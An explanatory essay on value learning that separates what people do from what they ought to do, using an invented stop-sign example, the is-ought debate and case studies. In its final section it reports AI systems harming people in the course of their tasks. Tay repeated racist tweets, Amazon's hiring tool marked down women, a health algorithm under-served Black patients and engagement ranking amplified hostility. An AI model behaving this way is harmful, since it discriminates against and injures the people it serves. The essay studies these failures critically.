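# Separating what people do from what they ought to do in systems that learn from human behaviour

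## What are descriptive and normative inputs, and how do learning systems use them?

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build systems that infer their goals from human data, so that designers do not have to write those goals out in full. Many tasks that people do easily have no obvious scoring rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, and warns that a simple hand-written rule will often produce behaviour that satisfies the rule but not the people who wrote it. Researchers therefore record what people do or ask them for judgements, and a program infers a goal or a way of acting from these records.

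It is easy to misdescribe what the records contain, partly because the word "values" has two meanings. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, separate what people in fact prefer from ethical principles that someone can reasonably defend. They think the difference matters because people come to know preferences and principles in different ways. It rests on the distinction between descriptive statements, which report how things are, and normative statements, which guide action by saying what someone ought to do or that something is good, bad or wrong.

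Kim and colleagues offer "Many people find deception to be unethical" as an example of a descriptive statement and "Lying is unethical" as an example of a normative one. Both mention ethics, which is why readers mix them up. But a pollster could confirm the statement about many people, and somebody who sees no harm in deception could accept the poll without changing their mind. It makes perfect sense to hold that most people think lying is wrong and that most people are mistaken. It makes no sense to hold that lying is wrong and that this is a mistake. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, applies the point to machines: people could be wrong in what they do and also in what they believe, so a record of either leaves open what a system ought to do. (How much this gap rules out is an old dispute in philosophy.)

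### Behaviour, reported judgements and adopted norms

Systems that learn from people receive three kinds of input: behaviour, reported judgements and adopted norms. The first two are descriptive inputs, which are data about what people do, choose, say or believe. Behaviour includes the routes people drive and the buttons they press. A reported judgement is a person's statement that something is right or wrong, and it is descriptive because it records that the person holds this view. An adopted norm is a normative input, a standard that designers, a community or a law have committed the system to, whatever people happen to do.

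*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) classes laws as explicit norms because their fixed, shared wording gives a community at least one way to tell violations from non-violations. The distance people keep from one another in conversation is also a norm, but it has no standard wording, so a designer who wanted to build it into a machine would first have to put it into words.

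An adopted standard is not necessarily correct, since a town can adopt a foolish traffic rule. The content of a traffic code is also a fact about the world, which anybody can look up. The code is a normative input when designers use it to decide which actions count as errors. If a historian fed the same code to a program as data about how legislators once thought, it would be a descriptive input.

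### The stop sign

In an invented example, researchers watch 1,000 drivers at a stop sign and then interview them. They see 900 roll through without halting, but 700 say in the interviews that drivers should come to a full stop, which the traffic code also requires. Since 900 and 700 add up to 1,600, at least 600 of the 1,000 drivers both rolled through and say that drivers should stop.

Training a separate learner on each of these three inputs produces three policies. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in a situation, or a probability for each possible action. Some learners reproduce the proportions in their data, while others work out which action scores best and always take it.

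| Input | Policy that reproduces the proportions | Policy that always takes the best-scoring action |
|---|---|---|
| What the 1,000 drivers did | Rolls through 90% of the time | Always rolls through |
| What the 1,000 drivers said | Rolls through 30% of the time | Always stops |
| What the traffic code requires | Always stops | Always stops |

Learners that reproduce the proportions in their data end up with three different policies. If each learner instead takes the best-scoring action, the one trained on interviews and the one trained on the code both stop, but they agree only because most of the drivers interviewed said that people should stop. If only 400 had said so, the interview learner would roll through while the code learner would still stop. Only the code learner would change if the legislature abolished the requirement to stop fully.

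Drivers' behaviour and traffic law diverge in the same way. Fox Business' *Tesla recalling 54,000 Full Self-Driving vehicles that may run stop signs* describes the rolling stop as a common practice that is largely illegal, even in California. In January 2022 Tesla reported a recall because its driver-assistance software could take cars through all-way stops without halting; the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2022), put the number of cars potentially affected at 53,822. The software apparently had not learned this from drivers. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* describes a function that a particular software release introduced, with a ceiling of 5.6 miles per hour, and that a later update would disable. The company had adopted a standard that differed from the law, so it matters who chooses the standard a system follows.

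### How imitation learning works

Imitation learning copies the rule by which people act. The program is given pairs of situations and the actions people took in them, and it fits a policy that predicts the action from the situation, as an image classifier predicts a label from a picture. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, note that the method does not need to assume the recorded actions were optimal. It does not need to assume they were right, either. Its only input is behaviour, so the only error it can register is a mismatch with what somebody did. At the stop sign, predicting a full stop counts as an error nine times out of ten.

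A designer can introduce a standard by choosing whose behaviour the system learns from. Gabriel considers a machine that learns good conduct by imitating a moral expert, and observes that someone must still decide who the expert is. If a designer keeps only the recordings of the 100 drivers who stopped, the imitator will stop every time. But the designer has to select those drivers using the traffic code or personal opinion, because the raw recordings don't indicate which drivers to copy.

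### How inverse reinforcement learning works

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward that the designer has specified. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Like imitation learning, the method learns from behaviour, but it also assumes that the people in the data had a goal and pursued it well.

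In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng pointed out how hard it is to specify exactly how a driver should trade one consideration against another. Their method assumes that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features. At a stop sign, these might include delay, discomfort and the risk of a collision. If the designer leaves out conformity with the traffic code, the method cannot learn a separate weight for it, however much data it has.

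Rawat and Rust give the general form. A person in state *s* takes action *a*, receives a reward *r(s, a)*, and moves to a new state with some probability. The person chooses so as to maximise the expected sum of rewards over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor between 0 and 1. Strictly, such a person would nearly always have a single best action in each state and would take it every time. Real people vary, so the models add random shocks, or circumstances that the person sees and the observer does not. Under a standard assumption about the shocks, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. For a single choice without later consequences, this comes to

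P(roll) / P(stop) = exp( r(roll) − r(stop) )

In the stop-sign data, the left side is 900/100, or 9, so the inferred reward for rolling exceeds the reward for stopping by ln 9, about 2.2 units. A new agent trained to maximise that reward, without shocks, will roll through every time, although only nine in ten drivers did.

The model also assumes that the drivers who stopped either saw something the observer missed, perhaps a pedestrian, or had a random change in preferences that morning. It cannot represent a driver who rolls through while believing it is wrong, although at least 600 of the 1,000 fit that description. Many other reward functions could also explain the same behaviour, which Rawat and Rust count among the field's basic difficulties.

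The distinction between what people do and what they ought to do hardly matters for some purposes. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a 360-million-parameter model of how people trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery when choosing routes. Recommendations based on the model improved a measure of global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. A route planner is largely meant to serve its users' preferences, so evidence of those preferences is close to what its designers need.

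### How learning from preference data works

Some behaviour is hard for a person to demonstrate and easy to recognise, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by asking people to compare. A contractor watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and marked which was better, or that they were equally good, or that no comparison was possible. The program then fitted a reward function to the choices. Write R(A) for the total estimated reward over clip A. The model is

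P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / ( exp R(A) + exp R(B) )

and the program adjusts its estimates until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as it can manage. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model; chess ratings rest on a similar idea. Meanwhile the agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning on the estimated reward, new clips of its behaviour go to the contractors, and the estimates improve. In the experiments people gave feedback on less than one per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment.

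Suppose the 1,000 drivers each watch a full stop and a rolling stop, and pick the clip in which the driver acts as drivers should. If their choices match their interviews, 700 pick the full stop, and the fitted reward is higher for the full stop by ln(7/3), about 0.85. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10 per cent chance that a rater answers at random. This raises the figure to about 0.96, because the model now counts some of the 300 dissenting answers as random. The calculation cannot show whether those 300 drivers made a mistake or hold a different view.

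Developers use the same method on language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic sequence. Developers train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect people's preferences between its responses, fit a reward model to those preferences, and then optimise the language model against the reward model.

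The question that raters answer determines which of the three inputs preference data supply. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a proposal for self-driving cars, annotators see two simulated drives and indicate which was more ethically appropriate, so the data consist of reported judgements. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments first read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, so their ratings conveyed a goal that the researchers had adopted. Commercial annotators receive much more detailed instructions. Lambert describes intricate documents, full of corner cases and priorities, on which buyer and supplier agree before work begins. He lists as an open question whether professional raters "follow the instructions or their innate values". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds cultural context and time pressure to the influences on a rater, and denies that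 preference data are ground truth in the way that the labels of a mathematical dataset are.

The stop-sign clips show that the kind of input depends on the question asked. Many drivers asked which car they would rather be in when late for work might answer according to how they drive. If asked which driver acted rightly, they report a judgement, and if asked which driver complied with the traffic code, nearly all of them should pick the full stop. Each question produces a file of the same form, two clips and a choice, so someone who received only the file, without the instructions, could not tell which kind of input it held.

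### Two senses of "norm"

The word "norm" can refer to what is common or to what is required. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) attributed part of the confusion in research on social norms to this ambiguity. They distinguished the descriptive norm, what most people do, from the injunctive norm, what most people approve or disapprove of. The two norms are easy to confuse because people often do what they approve of, but the norms can also conflict.

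Their experiments studied littering, which already violated a strong injunctive norm in American society. In one study, 139 visitors returning to a hospital car park found a handbill under the windscreen wiper and no bin nearby. When the researchers had covered the floor in litter beforehand, 41 per cent of visitors dropped the handbill, compared with 11 per cent when the floor was clean. The gap was wider, 54 per cent against 6, among visitors who had just watched a confederate of the researchers drop a handbill and so had reason to notice the floor. In a later study the floor was always littered, but for some visitors the researchers had swept the litter into piles, a sign that somebody disapproved. Among visitors who saw the confederate drop a handbill, 18 per cent littered when the litter was in piles and 45 per cent when it was scattered.

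The original studies found the least littering where a single piece of rubbish lay in an otherwise clean place, but a 2021 replication, summarised in FORRT's *Social Norms*, found that even one piece can lead people to litter. The replication did reproduce the effect of a clean or dirty setting. Two programs learning from behaviour, one watching visitors on the dirty floor and the other watching them on the clean one, would therefore learn quite different rates of littering, even though the visitors' society disapproved of littering in both cases.

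In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, Olson and Forbus (2022) adopt Cialdini's distinction and illustrate it with cheating, which is common but which few people would call permissible. They note that one can measure whether "People never eat on the bus" is true, but cannot measure "You should not eat on the bus" in that way. Their AI program stores how often an act occurs separately from whether it is permissible.

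What psychologists call an injunctive norm is a pattern in people's judgements, so as data it is a descriptive input. Cialdini and colleagues write that injunctive norms specify what ought to be done, which sounds normative in the philosopher's sense, but they define these norms by what most people approve or disapprove of, which a survey can establish. At the invented stop sign, the descriptive norm is to roll through and the injunctive norm, supported by 700 of the 1,000 drivers, is to halt. The traffic code would require the full stop even if all 1,000 drivers disapproved of it.

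## Does the gap between "is" and "ought" rule out learning values from behaviour?

An engineer who saw most drivers roll through the invented stop sign might conclude that a self-driving car may do so too. This argument infers what is permitted from a count of what drivers do. David Hume, the Scottish philosopher, complained about arguments of this kind in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He observed that writers on morality spend some time on what is the case and then suddenly turn to what ought to be, without explaining "how this new relation can be a deduction from others" of such a different kind.

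G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher, coined the term "naturalistic fallacy" in 1903 for the related mistake of defining "good" as some natural property, such as pleasantness. Moore argued that, whatever property someone proposes, it still makes sense to ask whether the things that have it are good. Philosophers now often use his term for any attempt to get an "ought" from an "is". Kim, Donaldson and Hooker use it this way in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) and apply it to value learning. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), they accuse many AI designers of committing the fallacy inadvertently.

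### The modest version of the argument

Philosophers disagree about how much the fallacy covers, so Kim and colleagues rely on a narrow version from Daniel Singer's *Mind the Is-Ought Gap* (2015). Singer claims only that "there are no valid arguments from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion". An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. The claim is compatible with several views about whether moral truths exist and how people come to know them.

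Kim and colleagues give this example: few people tell the truth, therefore not telling the truth is ethical. Their complaint is that the conclusion does not follow from the premise, whether or not it is true. They put the general rule in a formula, which holds for any conclusion *c* and the full set of premises *p* behind it:

(N*c* ∧ G*c*) → N*p*

Here N*c* means that the conclusion is normative, G*c* that it rests on those premises alone, and N*p* that at least one of the premises is normative. In words, if someone reaches a conclusion about what ought to be done from the stated premises alone, at least one of those premises must already concern what ought to be done. If none does, either the conclusion is not normative or its normative part has no support.

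The condition about support and Singer's word "relevantly" deal with a puzzle that the logician A. N. Prior published in 1960. From "Tea-drinking is common in England" it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The argument is valid, the premise is a plain fact, and the conclusion contains an "ought". But nobody who accepts the premise learns anything from the conclusion about how to treat New Zealanders. Singer therefore counts a conclusion as relevantly normative only if it has substantive implications for the situations the premises describe.

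### Why more data does not help

Singer also proves his claim, and the proof shows why a larger dataset makes no difference. He represents each possibility as a pair ⟨*w*, *n*⟩, where *w* is a complete description of the facts and *n* is a complete standard for what to do. A statement is non-normative if changing the standard never changes whether the statement is true. "Nine hundred of the 1,000 drivers rolled through" is non-normative, because the count is the same whether the right standard requires a full stop or permits rolling.

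Suppose a designer accepts the count but has not decided whether her car should stop. She then leaves open at least two pairs: ⟨*w*₁, *n*₁⟩, where the standard requires a stop, and ⟨*w*₂, *n*₂⟩, where it permits rolling. Every factual premise she accepts is true in both pairs, so any conclusion that validly follows from those premises is also true in both. Accepting that conclusion rules out neither pair, so she is still undecided.

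New observations could eliminate *w*₁ and leave her with *w*₂. She would then conclude that the car may roll, but only because she already held that it should stop if the facts are as in *w*₁ and may roll if they are as in *w*₂. She might think, for instance, that cars should do whatever most drivers do. Singer points out that the normative part of such reasoning comes from a prior commitment of this form. The commitment is a bridge premise, a normative statement that justifies the step from facts about people to a conclusion about what ought to be done.

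### Copying people and anchoring machines to principles

Kim and colleagues use the argument to sort designs for value learning. In mimetic alignment, a machine imitates value-related human activity, which includes preferences, survey results, large-scale data on behaviour and what people say about values. A self-driving car trained on interviews with drivers is therefore as mimetic as one trained on their driving. In anchored alignment, designers tie the machine's behaviour to intrinsic values, which don't derive their worth from a deeper value. Health is an intrinsic value, but money isn't, because it is valuable for what it buys. Hybrid alignment adds a mimetic component to anchored alignment.

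Their example is honesty. A machine is anchored if its designer programs it always to be honest, apart from the exceptions that moral philosophers commonly allow, such as lying to a would-be murderer about where his victim is. A machine that is only as honest as the average person is mimetic. If people on average became more deceitful, only the mimetic machine would follow them.

An adopted norm is not necessarily an anchor in this sense. The traffic code, for example, is not an intrinsic value, and some of its rules might not serve one. Kim and colleagues want designers to be able to trace a machine's behaviour back to an intrinsic value such as safety or fairness.

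A system that imitates people also copies their errors of judgement. Kim and colleagues cite research in which people who disliked an outcome judged the conduct behind it as less ethical. A faithful imitator would do the same. Kim and colleagues prefer anchored designs, including hybrids in which observation establishes the facts needed to apply a principle.

### The bridge premise

The obvious way round the argument is to supply the missing normative premise. At the stop sign, this gives:

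1. Most drivers roll through this stop sign.
2. Machines ought to have our values, and what most of us do shows what our values are.
3. Therefore the car ought to roll through.

The conclusion now follows, and Singer's proof does not count against it. Kim and colleagues accept that the premise "machines ought to have our values" can link a factual premise to a normative conclusion, but they give several reasons to think it is false. Research on behaviour finds that most people cheat a little, and machines that copied the cheating would cause harm. They also think the premise defeats itself, since people do not want to have the values they observe in one another. In their 2019 paper, they add that some societies have generally practised and condoned slavery or racism, and they call a version of the premise "unacceptable on its face".

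These objections apply to different readings of "our values". Cheating is a reason not to take values from behaviour. But many people who cheat presumably disapprove of it, much as at least 600 of the invented drivers rolled through while saying that drivers should stop. A system trained on people's judgements might therefore avoid this problem. It would not avoid the problem of slavery, which people condoned as well as practised. The charge of self-defeat is weaker, because someone can dislike much of what they see in others and still want machines to share the values that people would keep after careful thought.

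These are all moral objections. They persuade readers who already think that cheating and slavery are wrong, but logic alone would not persuade anyone else. They also don't rule out narrower bridge premises, such as "a route planner ought to serve its users' preferences". Few people would object to that premise as long as the planner did not, say, send lorries past a school at closing time.

Developers could instead keep the broad premise and screen out bad examples. Kim and colleagues reply that the machine's norms would then come from its trainers' ethical principles rather than from observed human values. They think this is reasonable, as long as the trainers formulate those principles carefully and justify them.

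Gabriel asks who counts as the moral expert when a system learns by imitation, and similar questions arise for other methods. Developers who learn values from large datasets must decide whether to include the behaviour of clearly unethical people. Developers who let simulated agents compete and keep the most moral ones need a criterion for "most moral". Gabriel still thinks there may be good reasons to train systems to understand human values and intuitions, but he denies that inference from human data can solve the problem by itself.

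### Assuming a utility function

Some designs build the normative assumption into the mathematics. In an assistance game, the machine assumes that the person has a utility function, a numerical scale on which every outcome has a value, and tries to estimate it by interacting with them. A defender of this method can say that nobody is deriving an "ought" from data, because the framework comes first and the data only fill in its parameters. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, answers that this relocates the gap without crossing it. The assumption that human values take the form of a utility function is, he argues, a normative commitment disguised as a modelling choice. (He also thinks the assumption is false, because some values have no common measure, which is a separate dispute.)

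Spizzirri is right that the normative step moves, but puts it in a slightly odd place. Whether people's choices fit a utility function is partly a factual question. An experimenter could find, for example, that someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, which no utility function fits. The normative step is the claim that a machine ought to increase the utility it has estimated. A psychologist could use the same model to predict what people will buy without making that claim.

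Spizzirri also argues that a recorded choice is ambiguous. A person who prefers answer A to answer B might be expressing a deep ethical commitment or a whim, going along with others, misunderstanding the options, or trying to influence how the AI will behave later. The record looks the same in every case. He concludes that no amount of behavioural data can resolve the ambiguity, because it concerns the gap between what someone chose and what they ought to choose.

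This conflates two problems. The first is whether a rater misunderstood the question, which is a fact about the rater that an interviewer might discover even if the choice alone does not reveal it. Formal results on inference address how far behaviour by itself can settle such questions. The second is Hume's problem, which would remain after the interview. A researcher who established that the choice expressed a deep ethical commitment would still have to ask whether the commitment was good and whether the machine should act on it.

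### Searle's promise

Some philosophers deny that every such argument needs a bridge premise. The best-known attempt to do without one comes from Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*. It has five steps:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones has promised to pay Smith.
3. So Jones has taken on an obligation to pay.
4. So Jones is under that obligation.
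5. So Jones ought to pay.

Searle adds premises between the steps and maintains that none of them is evaluative. The step from the words to the promise relies on a fact about English usage and some facts about the occasion, for instance that Jones is conscious, serious and not acting in a play. The step from the promise to the obligation relies only on the meaning of "promise". The last two steps hold only if other things are equal, since an emergency might release Jones from his debt. If a critic suspects that this qualification contains a hidden value judgement, Searle is willing to move it into the conclusion, which becomes "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay" and still contains an "ought".

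The natural objection is that the argument relies on a moral principle, that people ought to keep their promises. Searle replies that this principle is true by definition, like "triangles have three sides", because recognising something as a promise already means granting that, other things being equal, the speaker should keep it. He says that whether people ought to have an institution of promising at all is a separate question, external to the institution.

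Searle also considers an anthropologist who goes through the same steps while studying a foreign people. The anthropologist would report only that Jones did what these people call promising and that, according to them, he ought to pay. Searle accepts that this version contains nothing evaluative, but he denies that it harms his own version, in which the speaker uses the words "promise" and "ought" rather than merely reporting how others use them.

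By default, a program that learns from records is in the anthropologist's position. Its designers can have it store "according to these people, Jones ought to pay", which is a reported judgement, or have it treat Jones's debt as a reason to act. If they choose to have the machine honour human promises, they have answered Searle's external question without deriving the answer from the meaning of a word.

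Philosophers have not settled whether the derivation works. In *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics*, Butchard and D'Amico (2018) defend the related reply to Moore in Searle's book *Speech Acts* against critics who considered it a disaster. They point to Searle's idea of institutional facts, such as the fact that someone is married or owes money, which exist only because people follow certain rules.

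Woods and Maguire (2017), in *Model Theory, Hume's Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory*, show that Singer's proof cannot settle the matter either. They replace the standard *n* in each pair with an octopus and prove in the same way that no octopus-free premises yield a relevantly octopus-related conclusion. The proof works for anything given its own slot in the pair, so the result matters only if norms really do belong in a separate slot. Searle thinks that a world in which Jones has promised cannot be paired with a standard on which he has no obligation. On Singer's definitions, Searle's view makes a description of what Jones said into an ethical statement, which Woods and Maguire find hard to believe. Kim and colleagues adapted their formula from Woods and Maguire's paper, although Woods and Maguire criticise the version of the gap that Kim and colleagues take from Singer.

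Even if Searle is right, his argument is little help to somebody who wants to learn values from common behaviour. It works for acts that create obligations by convention, and rolling through a stop sign is not one of them. If drivers had to sign a promise to obey the traffic code before they got a licence, a Searle-style argument from their signatures would conclude that they ought to stop, even if 900 of them then rolled through the sign.

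### Naturalism and reward signals

Ethical naturalists hold that moral facts are natural facts, which people can learn about through observation. Peter Railton, who defended such a view in the 1980s, argued that a person's good is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person would want them to want. Moore argued that the question "but is it good?" always stays open. Naturalists can reply that a question may stay open because people have yet to learn that two descriptions refer to the same thing, as when people sensibly asked whether water was H₂O before they knew that it was.

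If Railton is right, facts about people determine what is good for them, and a machine could in principle learn it. But the relevant facts concern what drivers would want if they knew the accident figures and had thought it through. A count of rolling stops is at best indirect evidence of that. The learner also needs Railton's theory before it can interpret any data. A naturalist would call the theory a discovery about what goodness is, while Hume's followers would call it a bridge premise. Either way, designers have to adopt it and could be wrong.

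*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) starts from the ordinary experience of learning about one's own values. Someone may believe that they want power even if getting it hurts others somewhat, then find themselves far more squeamish about hurting people than they expected. On reflection they might decide that they would have felt this way all along. In that case, their beliefs about their values changed but the values themselves did not. But learning requires evidence, and using facts as evidence about values seems to require deriving an "ought" from an "is".

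Wentworth and Lorell, two AI alignment researchers, propose that the brain treats its reward signals as that evidence. In their model, the brain is like a viewer watching a computer-generated object on television. The object doesn't exist, but the viewer can still discover a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will be there later, because the images fit together as views of one thing. In the same way, a person's values are real to the extent that one consistent set of valuations would compactly explain the person's reward signals. They acknowledge that this is an empirical claim and that the signals might not fit together so well.

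The model also allows for bad evidence. When half the screen turns blue, the viewer blames the television. When a drug produces a rush of pleasure, a person can likewise blame the drug and keep the same view of their own values. One commenter on the post doubted this comparison because some people say they like and value the drug. Whether someone treats the rush as interference may depend on whether they are comfortable seeing themselves as a person who wants it.

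The proposal may well describe how people find out what they value, in the sense of what they in fact prefer. A cruel man could learn accurately from his reward signals that he enjoys hurting others and has no wish to change. Nothing would follow about whether he should hurt them or whether a machine should help him. His reward signals are also inside his brain, while a value learner usually has only his actions and words to learn from.

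### Entailment and evidence

Singer's proof covers valid arguments, and hardly anything a learning program does is valid in the logician's sense, because the program generalises from a sample to conclusions that go beyond its data. Singer acknowledges this limit in a footnote, where he sees no hope of proving a gap for every system of inference that goes beyond its premises, since someone could invent one that permits the step from "snow is white" to "Rachel ought to donate to charity". But he thinks something like the gap may hold for particular systems, such as generalising from observed cases.

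Probability theory gives one way to look into this. Let H₁ and H₂ be rival claims about what the car ought to do, and D the observed behaviour. Then

odds of H₁ against H₂ after seeing D = odds before × P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)

If drivers would behave the same way whichever claim were true, the last fraction equals 1 and the data change nothing. Behaviour counts as evidence only if the designer has some reason to think that what people do depends on what they ought to do.

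Suppose she grants that the car ought to use whichever manoeuvre is safer at this junction. She does not know which is safer, as a full stop might cause rear-end collisions, so she begins with even odds. She believes that each driver independently picks the safer manoeuvre 60 per cent of the time. She watches ten drivers, and nine roll through without stopping. The odds that rolling is safer are now (0.6/0.4)⁸, or about 25.6 to 1, so she should be about 96 per cent confident that the car ought to roll. If she believed instead that drivers are usually in a hurry and pick the safer manoeuvre only 40 per cent of the time, the same observations would make her about 96 per cent confident that the car ought to stop.

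So behaviour can be evidence about what ought to be done once someone has granted a normative premise, and a fairly modest premise may be enough. The argument from Hume to Singer is consistent with this. If it is sound, anyone who derives a standard for a machine from human behaviour has relied on a normative premise, whether or not they wrote it down. It does not follow that every such premise is false or that, as Kim and colleagues believe, principles must come from pure reasoning.

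Designers need not wait for philosophers to agree about the logic. Magnus and Mandle argue in *What Kind of Is-Ought Gap is There* (2017) that people can adopt rules of inference that either forbid or allow inferring norms from descriptions, and that the choice is practical and may differ from question to question. In the stop-sign calculation, the practical reason to keep the premises apart is that accident records could show that drivers pick the safer manoeuvre less often than the designer assumed, but not that safety is the wrong thing to aim for.

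Ordinary induction also needs an assumption. Predicting tomorrow's sunrise from earlier ones assumes that the future will resemble the past, and few people reject astronomy for that reason. But a wrong assumption about the sun would eventually produce a wrong prediction. A self-driving car that wrongly treats rolling stops as permissible could still predict other drivers accurately, so checking its predictions might never reveal the mistake.

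## What has gone wrong when systems took common behaviour as the standard?

Copying what people usually do sometimes works well. *Socially-Aware Navigation Using Topological Maps and Social Norm Learning* (Johnson and Kuipers, 2018) describes a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep right by watching pedestrians in University of Michigan buildings. Its program recorded pedestrians' positions between the left wall (0) and the right wall (1) of a corridor. It divided that range into equal bins and used the share of observations in each bin as the probability that a person walks there. When planning a route, it penalised the less popular positions.

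The researchers ran this version and an older one, which had no preference for either side, for about 90 minutes each among people who did not know about the experiment. The wheelchair's average position moved from 0.48 to 0.66. The new version passed oncoming pedestrians on the expected side in 88.5 per cent of 61 encounters, and the older version did so in 59.5 per cent of 42. Pedestrians walking along the corridors also kept an average of 15 to 20 centimetres further right when the new version was running.

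Kim and colleagues think this worked because the pedestrians behaved ethically. They warn that imitating people who jostle on a crowded New York street would produce a "demon wheelchair". This is only half right, because the wheelchair learned just where to place itself across a corridor or an opening between areas. A separate planner, built earlier, estimated the probability of a collision and contained preferences about passing distance that were not learned from pedestrians. The average passing distance was about half a metre in both versions. Imitating jostling pedestrians could have moved the wheelchair to another part of the pavement without making it jostle. The warning would apply if the researchers had let the wheelchair learn passing distances too.

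It also helped that keeping right is a convention, with little merit apart from the fact that other people do it. In a country where pedestrians keep left, the wheelchair ought to keep left. The bridge premise "do what most people here do" is hard to fault for a convention like this, but it is much weaker at a stop sign, where a full stop protects a pedestrian no matter how many other drivers roll through.

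Other systems learned things that are not right just because they are common. Some copied wrongdoing, and some copied errors or impulses. In others, the designers used a convenient record in place of what mattered.

### Copying wrongdoing

Microsoft's chatbot Tay was supposed to learn conversation from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Some of them sent it racist and misogynistic remarks, Tay replied with similar remarks, and Microsoft ended the experiment at once. The system used what people tweeted as its standard for how to talk to people.

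Kim and colleagues put Amazon's recruiting tool in the same group. Dastin (2018) reported on the tool for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five unnamed people familiar with the project. Since 2014, a team at Amazon had been building programs to give job applicants between one and five stars. The descriptive input was ten years of CVs, most of them from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). The programs used patterns in these CVs in place of a judgement about who would do the job well.

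In 2015 it emerged that Amazon's hiring tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. According to passages of Dastin's article reprinted by the blog Superpunch (2018), the tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the programs neutral to the terms it had found, but could not be sure they would not discriminate in other ways. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* gives this as the reason Amazon had abandoned the tool by early 2017. The reprint in Arab News (2018) adds that the results were almost random, so the tool would have been of little use even if it had been fair.

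It is less clear that the tool copied wrongdoing. A shortage of women among past applicants does not by itself make a program mark women down. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply to a company, which hires one in ten of each. The word "women's" doesn't help a program predict who gets hired, because the chances are the same with or without it. If the company instead hires one in ten men but only one in twenty equally qualified women, the program will learn to penalise the word, copying the company's discrimination.

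But a program could also score each CV by how closely it resembles the CVs of people the company hired. Since 80 of the 100 people hired were men, it would penalise the word even if the hiring had been fair. In *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an analysis for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman similarly argues that a tool that looks for CVs like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. Recruiter's description, that the models learned from patterns in past CVs, fits either kind of program. Amazon's tool may have copied discrimination, or its designers may have used resemblance as a convenient substitute for ability.

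### Using a convenient record in place of the thing that matters

American health systems use commercial programs to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used program that affected millions of patients. The standard was that help should go to the people who needed it most. The descriptive input was spending, because the program used the predicted cost of a patient's care as the measure of need.

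Spending reflects access to care as well as illness. Black patients had less access, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that among patients whom the program rated as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

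Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers to reduce it by changing what the system predicted. They combined predicted costs with the number of active chronic conditions a patient was predicted to have, which reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, the researchers judged such alternatives by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same risk score.

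Even if the program had predicted every bill to the dollar, a Black patient who rarely saw a doctor would still have looked healthier than a white patient with the same illnesses. The manufacturer and the researchers did not need to change the standard to address this, because they could replace the size of patients' bills with the number of their chronic conditions, which is also a descriptive input but fitted the standard better.

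### Copying error or impulse

Social media companies usually rank posts by predicted engagement, which includes clicks, replies and time spent watching. They use engagement as a proxy for what users want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how good a proxy it is on Twitter. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet, including whether the user wanted to be shown tweets like it.

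The algorithm selected tweets that were more hostile and partisan than those in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues measured the differences in standard deviations, a standard deviation being roughly the typical spread of scores among the chronological tweets. Hostility towards the other political side was 0.24 standard deviations higher, and anger in political tweets was 0.75 higher. Users said the algorithm's tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents.

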